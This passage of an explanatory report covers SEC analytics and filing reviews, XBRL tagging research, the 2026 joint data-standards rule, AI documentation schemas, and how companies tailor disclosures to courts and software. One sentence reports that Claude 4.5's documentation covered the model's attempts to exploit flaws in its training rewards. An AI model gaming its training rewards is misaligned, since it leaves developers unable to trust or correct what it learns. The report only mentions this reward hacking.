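Executives also paid penalties, though much smaller ones, of between $10,000 and $100,000. The first three cases brought in over $12 million from three companies and four individuals, according to Choi and Fontana's *The SEC Is Scrutinizing Earnings Management Practices*. The Rollins penalty was the initiative's largest up to then, according to Jaeger's *SEC issues highest penalty to date in data analytics case*. The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings.

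The SEC does not appear to have credited any named case to CIRA in the same way. This may be partly because a narrow test is easier to credit, while an investigation that starts from a dashboard of 230 measures may owe something to several of them and to a tip as well. But narrow tests also have real advantages. The SEC could use analysts' forecasts as a target set by outsiders, and it could calculate how often each digit should appear by chance. The suspicion was also precise enough that investigators knew which quarter's accounting entries to ask for. Lewis's 2012 speech describes a similar program, which searched hedge fund advisers' performance data for advisers that deserved a closer look and had already contributed to a number of successful cases.

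Even so, unusual digits prove little by themselves. If all ten digits are equally likely, an honest company has a 1.5% chance (0.9 to the power of 40) of going 40 quarters in a row without a 4 in the last place. Among 4,000 honest companies, about 59 would do so by chance. The SEC has not said how many companies its screen flagged, or how many of those it questioned or cleared, so the four cases could come from a list of ten names or several hundred.

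### The staff who read the filings

Most companies deal with the SEC through its Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff review their filings and write to them about those filings. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the agency to review every reporting company at least once every three years. The act also lists six factors for deciding which companies to review more often, including large restatements, a volatile share price and a high market value.

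The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025) is the most detailed public account of how this works. Just under 300 employees cover more than 7,400 companies. In the two fiscal years to September 2024, they completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports, or about 3,350 a year. They met the legal minimum under the three-year rule, which requires about 2,500 reviews a year, and had some room to look at riskier companies more often.

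Most of these reviews cover only part of the report. At a minimum, accountants check the financial statements and related disclosures. Lawyers and accountants read an entire annual report only "in limited cases", and the offices for life sciences and for energy and transportation completed no such full reviews in the two years. SEC staff may therefore not read some companies' risk factors for years, which is an argument for software that at least sorts them.

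The audit also found that staff rarely recorded why they had chosen a company for an extra review, and only one of nine industry offices did so consistently. Written guidance on the six factors had been in draft since 2017 and explained only one of them, market value. Without a record of the reasons, the SEC cannot easily tell whether companies chosen for, say, a volatile share price had worse disclosures than the rest, and so whether that signal is worth using. Management agreed to require staff to document their reasons, with a target date of February 2026.

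CIRA does not appear in the inspector general's account of how staff choose companies, although Lewis had named the filing reviewers among the intended users of its predecessor. The division keeps its selection criteria confidential to stop companies from gaming them, so the reviewers may use CIRA even though the account omits it. Automation had made slow progress. In 2022 a contractor recommended using machine learning to assign filings, screen repeat registrations and document reviews, but many of its recommendations were still under consideration in June 2025. Only 24 of the 109 reviewers who answered the inspector general's survey thought their process could be automated even in part. Yet 49 of the 91 who explained their answers suggested tasks to automate, such as collecting financial ratios and searching the agency's systems.

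### What comment letters change

A reviewer drafts a comment letter when a filing lacks information that would be material both to understanding the company and to deciding whether to invest. A second staff member normally checks the work, and the company usually has ten business days to reply. It can amend the filing, promise to change the next one or persuade the staff that nothing is wrong. The SEC publishes the correspondence at least 20 business days after the review ends. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, staff wrote most often about management's discussion of results, profit measures that depart from standard accounting rules, and the foreign ownership of companies based in China.

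Because the SEC publishes the letters, researchers have been able to study which companies receive them. Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013) found that companies were more likely to receive one if they were less profitable or more complex, had weaker governance, or used a small audit firm. Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) tested whether political connections protected companies and found that connected companies were more likely to receive letters. Both results suggest that the reviewers' judgement reflects real differences between companies, although neither study measured how many bad disclosures the reviewers missed.

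The evidence that disclosure improves is encouraging but less firm. Johnston and Petacchi (2017) found that the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices tended to narrow after these exchanges, which suggests that investors were more equally informed. But the letters may not have caused the change, because staff choose troubled companies, which often improve or explain themselves better without any letter.

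Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) partly avoided this problem by studying companies that had not received a letter. These companies changed their risk factors more when the SEC had questioned those of an industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. Their new text was also more specific. A few hundred reviewers can thus influence companies they never write to, but this depends on the letters being public and on companies being similar enough that a question to one applies to its rivals.

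### The AI Task Force

On 1 August 2025 the SEC announced a task force to speed up its use of AI, led by its new chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik. According to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, Chairman Paul Atkins said in a speech on 4 March 2026 that the agency's tools are meant to assess risks before examinations, detect possible misconduct, review disclosures faster, respond to public input on proposed rules and evaluate risks to the market as a whole. The SEC was already doing much of this with older methods in 2016.

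Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the work has gone. Szczepanik (2025), in *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan*, reported that staff already had access to several large language models, while the agency-wide framework for managing their risks was still a draft. The SEC publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but divisions may ask to leave some out. Slides by Gerig mention an entry for summarising comment letters, but these are letters from the public, most likely about proposed rules, not those that staff send to companies.

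Anyone searching for later records will also need the term "super intelligence." By October 2026 the SEC had substituted it for "artificial intelligence" on its web page on the subject, first published in 2024, and renamed the group the SI Task Force. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, reports that President Trump has since said the agency plans to make the term mandatory.

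The missing results have been a problem for longer than the changes of name. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, Congress requires the SEC to report every year on its procedures for examinations, investigations and filing reviews. But an assessment of procedures shows only whether they are sound and whether staff follow them. To measure missed fraud, the SEC would have to investigate a random sample of companies that its tools had rated as safe, and it has published no such exercise. Keeping the exact screen secret is reasonable, since a company that knew it could adjust its accounts to pass. However, the SEC could publish how many companies it flagged, questioned and cleared in past years without revealing the method.

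### Why a person handles every flag

SEC officials have held since 2012 that an algorithm's findings alone cannot justify enforcement. Chairman Atkins said in March 2026 that due process demands human involvement at every stage and that detection by an algorithm cannot be "the sole basis of an SEC enforcement action" (quoted in Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*, 2026). Bauguess had said almost the same in 2017.

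The law is one reason. To bring a securities fraud case, as Bauguess explained in 2016, the SEC has to show that there was a material misrepresentation or omission, that it was connected with the purchase or sale of securities, and that the person responsible acted with intent or knowledge. A risk score doesn't prove any of these. Many of the programs don't identify a particular act that might be illegal, so someone has to work out what the company may have done wrong. Rules on record-keeping and internal controls don't require proof of intent, but the SEC still needs evidence of what happened inside the company.

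That evidence is seldom in the filing. Interface's quarterly reports showed profits that looked ordinary, and only its internal ledgers could show that some of the accounting entries behind them were unsupported. The SEC can compel a company to hand over such records and its executives to testify. Without those powers, the initiative could only have identified companies with unusual digits in their filings.

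## Machine-readable data and the studies of its introduction

The 230 measures on CIRA, the dashboard that succeeded the SEC's Accounting Quality Model, depend on tags that companies attach to the figures in their filings to state what each number is. Without tags, a program has to infer whether one company's "net sales" and another's "operating revenues" are the same item, and whether "1,000" means a thousand dollars or a thousand million. The SEC made tagging in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) compulsory in three waves from 2009, starting with the largest companies, which let researchers compare companies that had begun to tag with companies that had not.

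### One tagged figure

The SEC rule that introduced the requirement, *Interactive Data To Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), gives the example of a company with net sales of $1,000,000. The table shows what the company would attach to that figure, using an invented period and company number.

| Part of the tag | Content | What it tells the software |
|---|---|---|
| Element | Net sales | What the number measures |
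| Value | 1000000 | The full amount, even if the printed table is in thousands |
| Unit | US dollars | The currency |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | The year the sales belong to |
| Company | 0001234567 | Which filer it is, even after a change of name |

Where it matters, the tag also shows whether the figure is actual, restated or a forecast.

The element comes from a shared dictionary, the taxonomy. Each entry has a standard label, a definition and, if there is one, a reference to the accounting rule behind it. In 2006 the SEC hired XBRL US, a non-profit, to write the dictionary for American accounts, and staff of the board that sets American accounting standards reviewed it. XBRL US did not have to decide what counts as revenue, because accountants had already done so.

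A company that prefers the name "operating revenues" to the standard "net revenues" can change the label and keep the element, and software will still identify the item. But if the bakery chain from earlier sections earns money by renting out its ovens at night, and the dictionary has no suitable entry, the chain creates its own element, called a custom tag. Software can read the amount but cannot match it with anything in other companies' reports. The SEC therefore allows a custom tag only if no appropriate standard element exists, and not just because a company prefers a different name.

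Companies can tag text as well. At first they tagged each footnote to the accounts as a single block, and a year later they also had to tag the amounts inside it. They now tag some passages outside the accounts, including their 10-K descriptions of how they manage cybersecurity risk and their 8-K reports of material cyberattacks.

### Three waves and a change of format

Until 2019, most companies published a readable report and attached a tagged copy of the accounts as a separate file. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) put the tags inside the readable document, so that people and software use the same file. The table combines the dates in the 2009 rule with those in XBRL International's *SEC rules affect all US filers over next 3 years*. The table covers companies that use American accounting standards, and each date refers to the end of the reporting period.

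| Companies | Separate tagged file from | Tags inside the report from |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 with over $5 billion of publicly held shares | 15 June 2009 | 15 June 2019 |
| Others with at least $700 million | 15 June 2010 | 15 June 2019 |
| Mid-sized companies | 15 June 2011 | 15 June 2020 |
| Smaller companies | 15 June 2011 | 15 June 2021 |

Most studies of the first phase-in use a method called difference-in-differences:

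effect = (change at companies that started tagging) − (change at companies that had not started)

Suppose the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices fell from 10 cents to 8 at the first group and from 20 cents to 19 at the second. The estimated effect is −2 − (−1) = −1 cent. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a calmer market, but not of events that affected large companies differently. This is a concern because the first wave contained only the largest companies and began during the recovery from the financial crisis. The later waves help because one year's events are unlikely to explain a change that appears in 2009, 2010 and 2011, each time at the companies that have just started filing machine-readable data.

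### Effects on trading and analysts

Early evidence suggested that tagging gave large investors an advantage, although the SEC had expected it to help small investors most by giving them for free the kind of data that large institutions had been buying. Researchers compared the first companies to tag with similar companies that had not yet started, before and after the mandate. Around the 10-K filing, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened at the companies that tagged, which the researchers took as a sign of large investors' advantage. A given amount of trading also moved those companies' share prices more, and trading volume fell, especially in small trades. The results held when the researchers left out financial firms and filings from late 2008, although the effects seemed to weaken somewhat in later years.

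One plausible reason is that few people could use the data at first. In a 2012 Columbia Business School survey, only two of the 26 analysts and investors (8%) used XBRL data in their work. Good software for analysing it was scarce, and investors who could afford to build their own had an advantage until others caught up.

Other researchers studied 428 companies from the first wave and viewed tagging more favourably. After the companies began tagging, their share prices swung less around filings and absorbed information more efficiently. Prices can become less volatile while bid-ask spreads widen, since the two measure different things, but the two teams disagree about whether tagging left investors more equally informed. Both studies also cover the first years of tagging, when companies were still learning to tag and investors were still learning to use the tags.

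Investors seem to have expected the XBRL mandate to be worth its cost. *The Economic Impact of the XBRL Mandate* measured how American shares moved on the dates of events leading to the mandate, using countries without one to estimate how those shares would otherwise have moved. The reaction was positive. This is evidence only of what investors expected, and other news on the same dates may have affected the estimate.

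SEC staff summarise the later research more confidently in their *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2025). They credit tagging with more informative share prices, a smaller advantage for insiders and, in some cases, lower audit fees. They are more cautious about analysts, writing that the introduction of XBRL "appears to be correlated" with more accurate forecasts. That finding concerns forecast accuracy, not the number of analysts following a company. Because SEC staff run the programme, they may also be inclined to see it as a success.

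The move to embedded tags is a cleaner test of the effect of convenience, because in financial statements it mainly changed where the tags were. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* reports that share prices reflected financial information faster at companies that had switched.

### Effects on what companies reported

Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more figures in their footnotes once they had to tag the amounts there, compared with matched companies that did not yet have to. The tagging rules did not require any new information, so the additions were voluntary. The increase was often larger where detailed information mattered more to readers, and smaller at companies that already attracted much attention. This suggests that companies disclose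 more when they expect readers to be able to use the information, which is a more useful finding for a regulator than a small movement in share prices.

Tagging may also have discouraged companies from adjusting their profits. In *Does XBRL Adoption Constrain Earnings Management?*, Kim, Kim and Lim (2019) used all three waves to study discretionary accruals, the part of profit that depends on managers' judgement. They found that these accruals became significantly smaller after companies adopted XBRL. Because researchers can only estimate discretionary accruals, the fall may also have causes unrelated to honesty.

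The evidence that tags help to catch misreporting is thinner. In the 2025 report, SEC staff mention using tagged data in two enforcement matters, an action in 2023 and an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. They write that such violations would have been much harder to find without the data, but do not explain what the data revealed in either matter. Researchers also disagree about whether more tags are better. Some associate many tags, especially custom ones, with complex accounts that confuse readers, while others find that more tags give outsiders more clues to misconduct.

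The phase-in research relied on hundreds of companies starting to tag their filings on dates they had not chosen, and on share prices to measure what changed. These conditions have little to do with XBRL itself, but without them researchers could not have separated the effect of tagging from everything else that happened after 2009.

### Errors, invented tags and costs

In 2010 the website CFO.com reported about 18,000 tagging errors in the filings made by then, affecting roughly 1% of tags. Most were easy to fix, such as a minus sign instead of a plus. Software can often detect such errors, because sales are rarely negative and the parts of a balance sheet have to add up. It is less likely to detect a plausible amount tagged with the wrong element.

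The SEC now gives companies free checks to run before they file, and it treats tagging errors more strictly. When the tags were in a separate file, the filing system dropped that file if it had a major technical error and accepted the rest of the filing. Now that the tags are embedded, the system suspends the whole filing until the company corrects the error, according to a legal analysis carried by Mondaq. In September 2023, the SEC published a sample letter with examples of comments its staff might send about tagging. XBRL US (2018) noted that the switch to embedded tags did not require auditors to check them.

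Custom tags have proved harder to reduce. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024), a series of staff analyses of annual reports, puts them at 20% of the tags on individual items in 2014 and 17% in 2019. In 2020 the share rose to between 19% and 21%, depending on company size. XBRL US (2025) gives 18% for 2023 and 17% for 2024. The staff began including text-related tags in their count in the 2021 analysis, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable.

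Some companies had invented tags only to make the separate file look like the printed accounts. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Inline XBRL* (2018) quotes the SEC's expectation that embedding the tags in the filing would give them less reason to do so. Yet the 2020 rise in custom tags came when well over half of filers had already switched. The pandemic may explain some of the rise, because it gave companies unusual items to report, but the staff offered no explanation. Their figures also do not separate legitimate custom tags, such as one for an unusual source of income, from tags that companies invented because they overlooked a standard element. These unnecessary tags make accounts harder to compare.

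Tagging costs companies relatively little. A 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller companies, cited in the 2025 staff report, found a median price of $2,500 a year to have a contractor do all the work. Another survey that year, of 139 mostly Nasdaq-listed companies, found a median of $7,500 for each quarterly report. The SEC assumes 53 hours of staff time per filing, while XBRL US found about 22 in a survey of only 26 companies. Writing and updating the dictionary is the larger task, and thousands of filers benefit from it.

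### The joint rule of 2026

Other American financial regulators collect data in their own formats, and the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 directs them to make it compatible. Nine federal bodies, including the SEC and the Treasury, adopted the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* in June 2026, and the rule took effect on 1 October.

The rule sets seven common identifiers for companies, financial products, dates, places and currencies. The most important is the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company or other legal entity. The Data Foundation's *Financial Data Transparency Act (FDTA) Final Rule* (2026) traces this identifier to the 2008 crisis, when regulators struggled to add up what others stood to lose from a failing firm because their systems identified the same firm in different ways.

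The agencies chose principles that a data format must meet as far as practicable. The format must make data searchable and readable by software, include definitions that software can also read, link each item to the legal requirement it meets, and be free of proprietary restrictions. XBRL and several simpler formats can satisfy these conditions. An ordinary PDF cannot, because a computer cannot easily process it without human help or some loss of meaning. A PDF qualifies only if its contents follow a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and what they mean.

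The agencies argued that naming one format would tie them to it even after better ones appeared. The Data Foundation, a non-profit group that campaigned for the Act, wanted the agencies to require formats based on XBRL, and it regrets that the rule contains no shared taxonomy. Its concern about the taxonomy is stronger, because software can convert one well-described format into another but can't make two regulators' totals comparable if they define "loan" differently.

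The joint rule does not change what companies must report. Each agency must first apply the standards to its own forms, and most, including the SEC, must put their versions into effect within two years of the joint rule. Agencies may adapt the standards or adopt others, and the Act does not require them to collect anything new. When the Data Foundation published its analysis on 9 June 2026, no agency had proposed its own rule.

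### AI documents without a dictionary

Frontier developers have no common set of labels for their safety documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under 8.

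These numbers probably make the frontier developers look less consistent than they are, because most of the documents came from Hugging Face and the paper gives no separate count for the five leading models. Many labels must also be near-synonyms, such as "Usage" and "How to use", which a short conversion table could merge. Differences in content are a bigger obstacle, because a shared dictionary cannot help a reader compare two companies on a subject that only one of them discusses. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised its environmental footprint, while Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the model's welfare and its attempts to exploit flaws in its training rewards.

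Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields that every important model's documentation should contain, including its intended use, the exact names of its main tests and its known risks. Developers would publish these fields in a small data file alongside the prose. Four of the five leading developers in the study (Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) published their documents as PDFs. Under the financial regulators' definition, a PDF that follows no schema is not machine-readable, even if a person can easily search it.

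### Evaluation Cards and rival schemas

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on test results, the part of AI documentation most like a set of accounts. It lists 15 earlier documentation standards and tools, most of which cover only one part of the problem. Every Eval Ever is a common format for recording how someone ran a test and what the model scored, and Auto-BenchmarkCards uses a language model to compile descriptions of the tests themselves. The cards link these two sources to basic facts about each model, much as an XBRL tag links a number to its meaning, period and company.

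One example is GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a name that could refer to several collections of mathematics problems. The card records that this score is the accuracy on the advanced part of one version, MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A developer could therefore report 0.95 on another part without contradicting it. The system also recognises "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model. Company numbers serve the same purpose in securities filings.

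The researchers applied the cards to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. They looked for the settings needed to repeat each test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure. For 180 pairs of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had reported a result. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them.

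Documentation of the tests was also sparse. The median test had 10.7% of the information in the 28-field schema. Some of this may reflect gaps in the database more than poor reporting, because the researchers had matching descriptions for only 211 of the 635 tests. The database may also be missing details that developers did report, such as a temperature setting on page 90 of a PDF.

For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different test settings may explain some of these gaps, but nobody can tell without a record of the settings.

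### What a tag can hold

Test scores are well suited to tagging because each has a value, a date and a named test. Other parts of a safety document are less suited to it.

| Content | What developers could tag now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | The value, model, test, settings and tester | Agreement on which tests to report |
| Date of a test | The date and the exact version of the model | A common identifier for model versions |
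| Numerical risk threshold | The number and the measure it refers to | Thresholds that mean the same at different companies |
| Threshold in words, such as "meaningful help to a novice" | The whole passage, as a block of text | An agreed definition and a way to measure it |
| Argument that a model is safe | The whole passage, as a block of text | An agreed way to record the premises and the evidence for each |

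Suppose a developer writes that its model solved 20% of a set of virology problems, that experts solve 60%, and that the model therefore adds little risk. A program could compare the two percentages with those of every other developer. But two reviewers could accept both percentages and still disagree about the conclusion, because it also depends on whether the problems resemble the work of making a weapon and whether the testers got the model's best performance.

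Thresholds raise a problem that financial tagging mostly avoided. XBRL tags could use the definition of net sales in existing accounting standards, but each AI developer decides for itself what counts as a dangerous capability. Two companies could both tag a model as "below threshold" while using very different thresholds. The tags would look comparable but would in effect be custom tags with the same name. A dictionary that left the definitions to developers would also have to track every safety framework revision that changed one.

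### Whether language models make tags unnecessary

A language model can recognise a section on usage without anyone first reducing 97 labels to one. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches the web for a model's documentation, then uses three language models to judge whether each required subject is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent, and takes the majority answer. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, so a regulator could repeat the exercise every day. The result also weakens the Data Foundation's argument that AI systems cannot use ordinary documents without expensive preparation.

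However, finding a subject is easier than extracting the right number. The paper reports no comparison with human readers, and three language models can make the same mistake. A high score means only that a developer has covered the listed subjects; its tests may still be unsound or its model unsafe. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might write to raise their scores, though they expect the demand for specific detail to limit this.

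Tags and language models also work well together. In the 2025 report to Congress, SEC staff cite research in which language models made fewer errors on financial tasks when they received structured data instead of web pages or plain text. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap. But even a better model cannot recover a test setting that the developer never published, which is the problem Reuel and colleagues found. A required field left blank would show the omission, whereas a model reading the prose might miss it or guess the setting.

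A tag also makes clear who is responsible for an interpretation. Without one, a regulator's software might read "20%" as the score of the released model when it belonged to an earlier version, and the mistake would be the regulator's. A developer that tags the score with the wrong version has made a false statement, which the regulator can ask it to correct. Language models can draft the tags from the finished document, so checking a few dozen fields would add little to the developer's work of writing a 120-page system card.

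## How companies write once courts, regulators and machines read them

Blankespoor found that companies put more figures in their footnotes once software could read those footnotes. That change helped readers, but companies also adapt in ways that make their reports less informative. The measures described so far work less well when a company's wording reflects not only its circumstances but also what the company expects a judge, an SEC reviewer or a trading program to do with that wording.

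### What judges and SEC staff reward

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a safe harbour for forecasts and other forward-looking statements if they come with "meaningful" warnings. Suppose the bakery chain from earlier sections forecasts 10% growth, then loses its largest customer, Northgate Foods, and shareholders sue. If the judge finds the chain's risk factors adequate, the claims about the forecast will usually fail early, without anyone examining what the managers knew. Otherwise the chain may face a costly search through its internal documents. The warning "We depend on key customers" covers the loss of any customer, whereas a warning about Northgate alone would give investors more information but would not cover the loss of a different supermarket.

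The congressional report on the Act said that boilerplate would not be enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) tested whether courts and SEC staff follow that principle. It found instead that longer and more boilerplate risk factors were less likely to fail review by either.

The working-paper version, *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), describes the tests in detail. The researchers first read more than 500 court opinions. Judges' most common reason for accepting a company's risk factors was simply that the company had warned that results could differ from its forecasts. They most often rejected risk factors after finding that the company had left out a material risk. Some judges relied on length when accepting them. One, dismissing a suit against Motorola, noted that the company's risk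 factors were "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another court accepted wording because it was "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court.

For the statistical tests, the researchers used 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which the judge had ruled explicitly on the warnings, and the 231 related annual reports. Their SEC sample had 33,725 company-years, 1,607 of which drew a comment letter about risk factors. They measured vagueness by how few names, dates and amounts a section contained, following Hope and colleagues, and standardisation by the share of text in phrases common in the company's industry. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.22, so a section can be vague without being standardised. The table compares companies at the 75th percentile for each trait with companies at the 25th.

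| Trait of the risk section | Chance that a judge finds it inadequate | Chance of an SEC comment letter about it |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than that of the most similar company | 7.6% lower | No significant link |
| Vaguer than that of the most similar company | 13.7% lower | No significant link once the other traits are included |
| More standardised within the industry | No significant link | About 0.5% lower |

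Vagueness affected court outcomes mainly through missing names rather than missing numbers. Hope and colleagues had found that share prices reacted to numbers in risk factors but not detectably to names. Together, these results suggest that a company can omit names for legal protection with little effect on its share price.

Wording common within a company's own industry was associated with fewer letters from SEC staff, while wording common across all industries was associated with neither more nor fewer. Reviewers specialise by industry, so they may judge what is normal by competitors' reports. Yet their most frequent complaint is a lack of specificity, and they seldom ask for less text. In a random sample of 200 letters, they asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 and to remove one in 7.

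These correlations do not prove that vague writing helps companies win cases. Companies with long, vague sections may also write better warnings in ways the researchers did not measure. The court sample is small and includes only cases that reached a ruling on the warnings, and some lawsuits contributed several reports. The finding on length is weaker than the one on vagueness because it lost much of its statistical significance once the researchers controlled for the topics companies discussed.

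Companies' filings after court rulings offer stronger evidence that they adapt. According to the 2021 article, competitors borrowed a company's wording more often once a judge had accepted it, and lengthened their own sections in response to court assessments. Companies also get help from their advisers. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of clients' risk factors and SEC comment letters, and uses it to estimate how likely a client is to receive a letter.

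Companies can also copy one another's warnings without a ruling to follow. Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard examined Covid-19 warnings from 2020 to 2023 and found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest ones, as quoted in Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors*. As noted earlier, some of the overlap may not have been copying.

### Writing for a word list

Software accounted for most downloads of company filings well before chatbots arrived. NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports that automated downloads of 10-Ks and 10-Qs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and from 39% to 78% of all downloads. Cohen and colleagues had excluded such downloads to study human readers, but Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used them to estimate how much each company could expect software to read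 its reports.

Companies that expected more machine readers produced files that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that a program could recognise. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. This is harmless and probably useful to everyone. The study's finding about tone is more troubling.

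Programs that scored the tone of a filing had long relied on the Harvard dictionary, a general list of positive and negative words. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list made for finance, which soon became a standard tool. If companies were writing for software, its publication should have led them to avoid words on the new list, but it gave them no new reason to avoid negative words that appeared only in the Harvard dictionary.

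After 2011, companies with many machine readers cut their use of the finance list's negative words relative to negative words found only on the Harvard list. When the machine share of downloads was one standard deviation higher, the listed negative words' share of the text tended to fall by 0.1 percentage points, or about 50 words in a report of 50,000. That change is too small to notice in one report, but it could distort a comparison of thousands. These companies also seemed to adjust their use of words that the list classes as uncertain, litigious, or expressing strong or weak confidence.

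Companies may also have used fewer negative words because they were doing better. The comparison with the Harvard dictionary only partly rules this out, because Loughran and McDonald chose words that are negative in a financial setting, and an improving business might use fewer of those without using fewer of the Harvard words. The timing makes this explanation less likely, since results would have to have improved more at companies whose filings robots download heavily, specifically after the list appeared in 2011. But that was during the recovery from the financial crisis, and those companies may have recovered differently from others.

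The 2023 article adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that interprets words in context. It also adds a second measure of machine readership, stock ownership by investors equipped with AI. Both additions support the researchers' explanation, since an unrelated trend would have to fit two dates and two measures. Companies might still have been responding to human analysts who had read about the word list, but the list would have lost accuracy in that case too.

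Cao's *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* reports in its abstract that the response was stronger among companies that needed outside finance and among those with a lower risk of lawsuits. Companies that need finance have more to gain from a favourable score, and softening bad news is less risky for companies that are less likely to be sued. Legal liability therefore matters to the research on filings, because it probably limits how far companies will go to score well with the software.

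Managers may have adapted their speech too. In recordings of investor calls from 2010 to 2016, voice-analysis software rated managers as sounding more positive and excited at companies that expected more machine readers. This test has no clear before-and-after date, so it is less convincing than the one based on the word list.

### Filings written for and with language models

Swapping a listed word for a synonym is not enough to fool a language model, but a company can give the same model a draft, ask what the report implies about the company's prospects and revise until the answer improves. Cao and colleagues' evidence makes this plausible, although it comes mostly from simpler tools. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* cites early evidence by Engel linking how companies tag their filings to the presence of investors who use AI.

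A model may not use what it finds in a report, even when the report is easy for it to read. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) distinguishes retrieving a fact from letting it affect a judgement. A model may correctly quote a footnote about a lawsuit when asked for it, yet give it no weight when asked whether to buy the shares. Companies could exploit this by disclosing bad news accurately in a place or form that rarely changes a model's conclusion. A regulator would not notice if it tested its software only on finding facts.

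Companies also use language models to write. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports an estimate that generative AI accounted for up to 4.5% of new text in company disclosures in 2024. It also cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 60% of investor-relations staff said they already used AI at work. The share of AI-written text has probably grown since then, but it is hard to estimate because people edit what a model drafts. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of British annual reports, cites Chiu's (2025) concern that drafting with AI changes who the author of a disclosure is.

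The methods in earlier sections would become less reliable in two ways. If many companies draft with the same few models, their wording may converge even though none has copied another, which would raise boilerplate scores. And if a company uses a model to rewrite last year's report for style, its similarity score will fall although nothing has happened to the business. Comparing the substance of each risk from year to year would avoid the second problem, but it would mean relying on another model to determine what counts as substance.

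The amount companies write about AI can be a poor guide to how much they report using it. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in SEC filings, and a sample of its labels was audited. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of these passages grew about sixfold, but the number describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. An investor who took mentions of AI as a sign of its use would have overestimated the growth in reported use by about a factor of two. The study did not check whether the systems companies described existed or worked.

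### When everyone gives the same warning

Official guidance can make a disclosure less informative even if no company tries to mislead anyone. In October 2011 SEC staff issued guidance on when companies should disclose cybersecurity risks and attacks. Li, No and Wang (2018) studied whether companies that disclosed a cybersecurity risk factor were more likely to report a breach later. Before the guidance they were, but afterwards the link weakened, which is consistent with companies including the warning regardless of their exposure.

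An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 companies, 100 are highly exposed and have a 10% chance of a breach in the following year, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. Before the guidance, 60 of the exposed companies and 90 of the others include a warning. Afterwards, 95 of the exposed companies and 810 of the others do.

| | Companies with a warning | Expected breach rate | Companies without one | Expected breach rate |
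|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before guidance | 150 | 4.6% | 850 | 1.4% |
| After guidance | 905 | 1.9% | 95 | 1.5% |

Before the guidance, a company with a warning is more than three times as likely to suffer a breach as one without. Afterwards it is only about 1.3 times as likely, although each company's risk has not changed and every warning is true. A regulator that chose companies for inspection by this warning would now have to inspect 905.

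The guidance in this example succeeds in getting thirty-five exposed companies that had been silent to warn their investors. But it also makes the presence of a warning a poor way to tell companies apart, so a reader has to look at the details instead. In real data, the link could also weaken without new guidance. If attackers began to target a wider range of companies, or if companies became better at detecting breaches, earlier signs of exposure would predict less.

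### What makes a measure hard to game

A measure that was informative while nobody acted on it becomes less informative once people gain by scoring well on it. Economists often call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In filings, how quickly this happens depends largely on how easily a company can improve its score without changing anything else.

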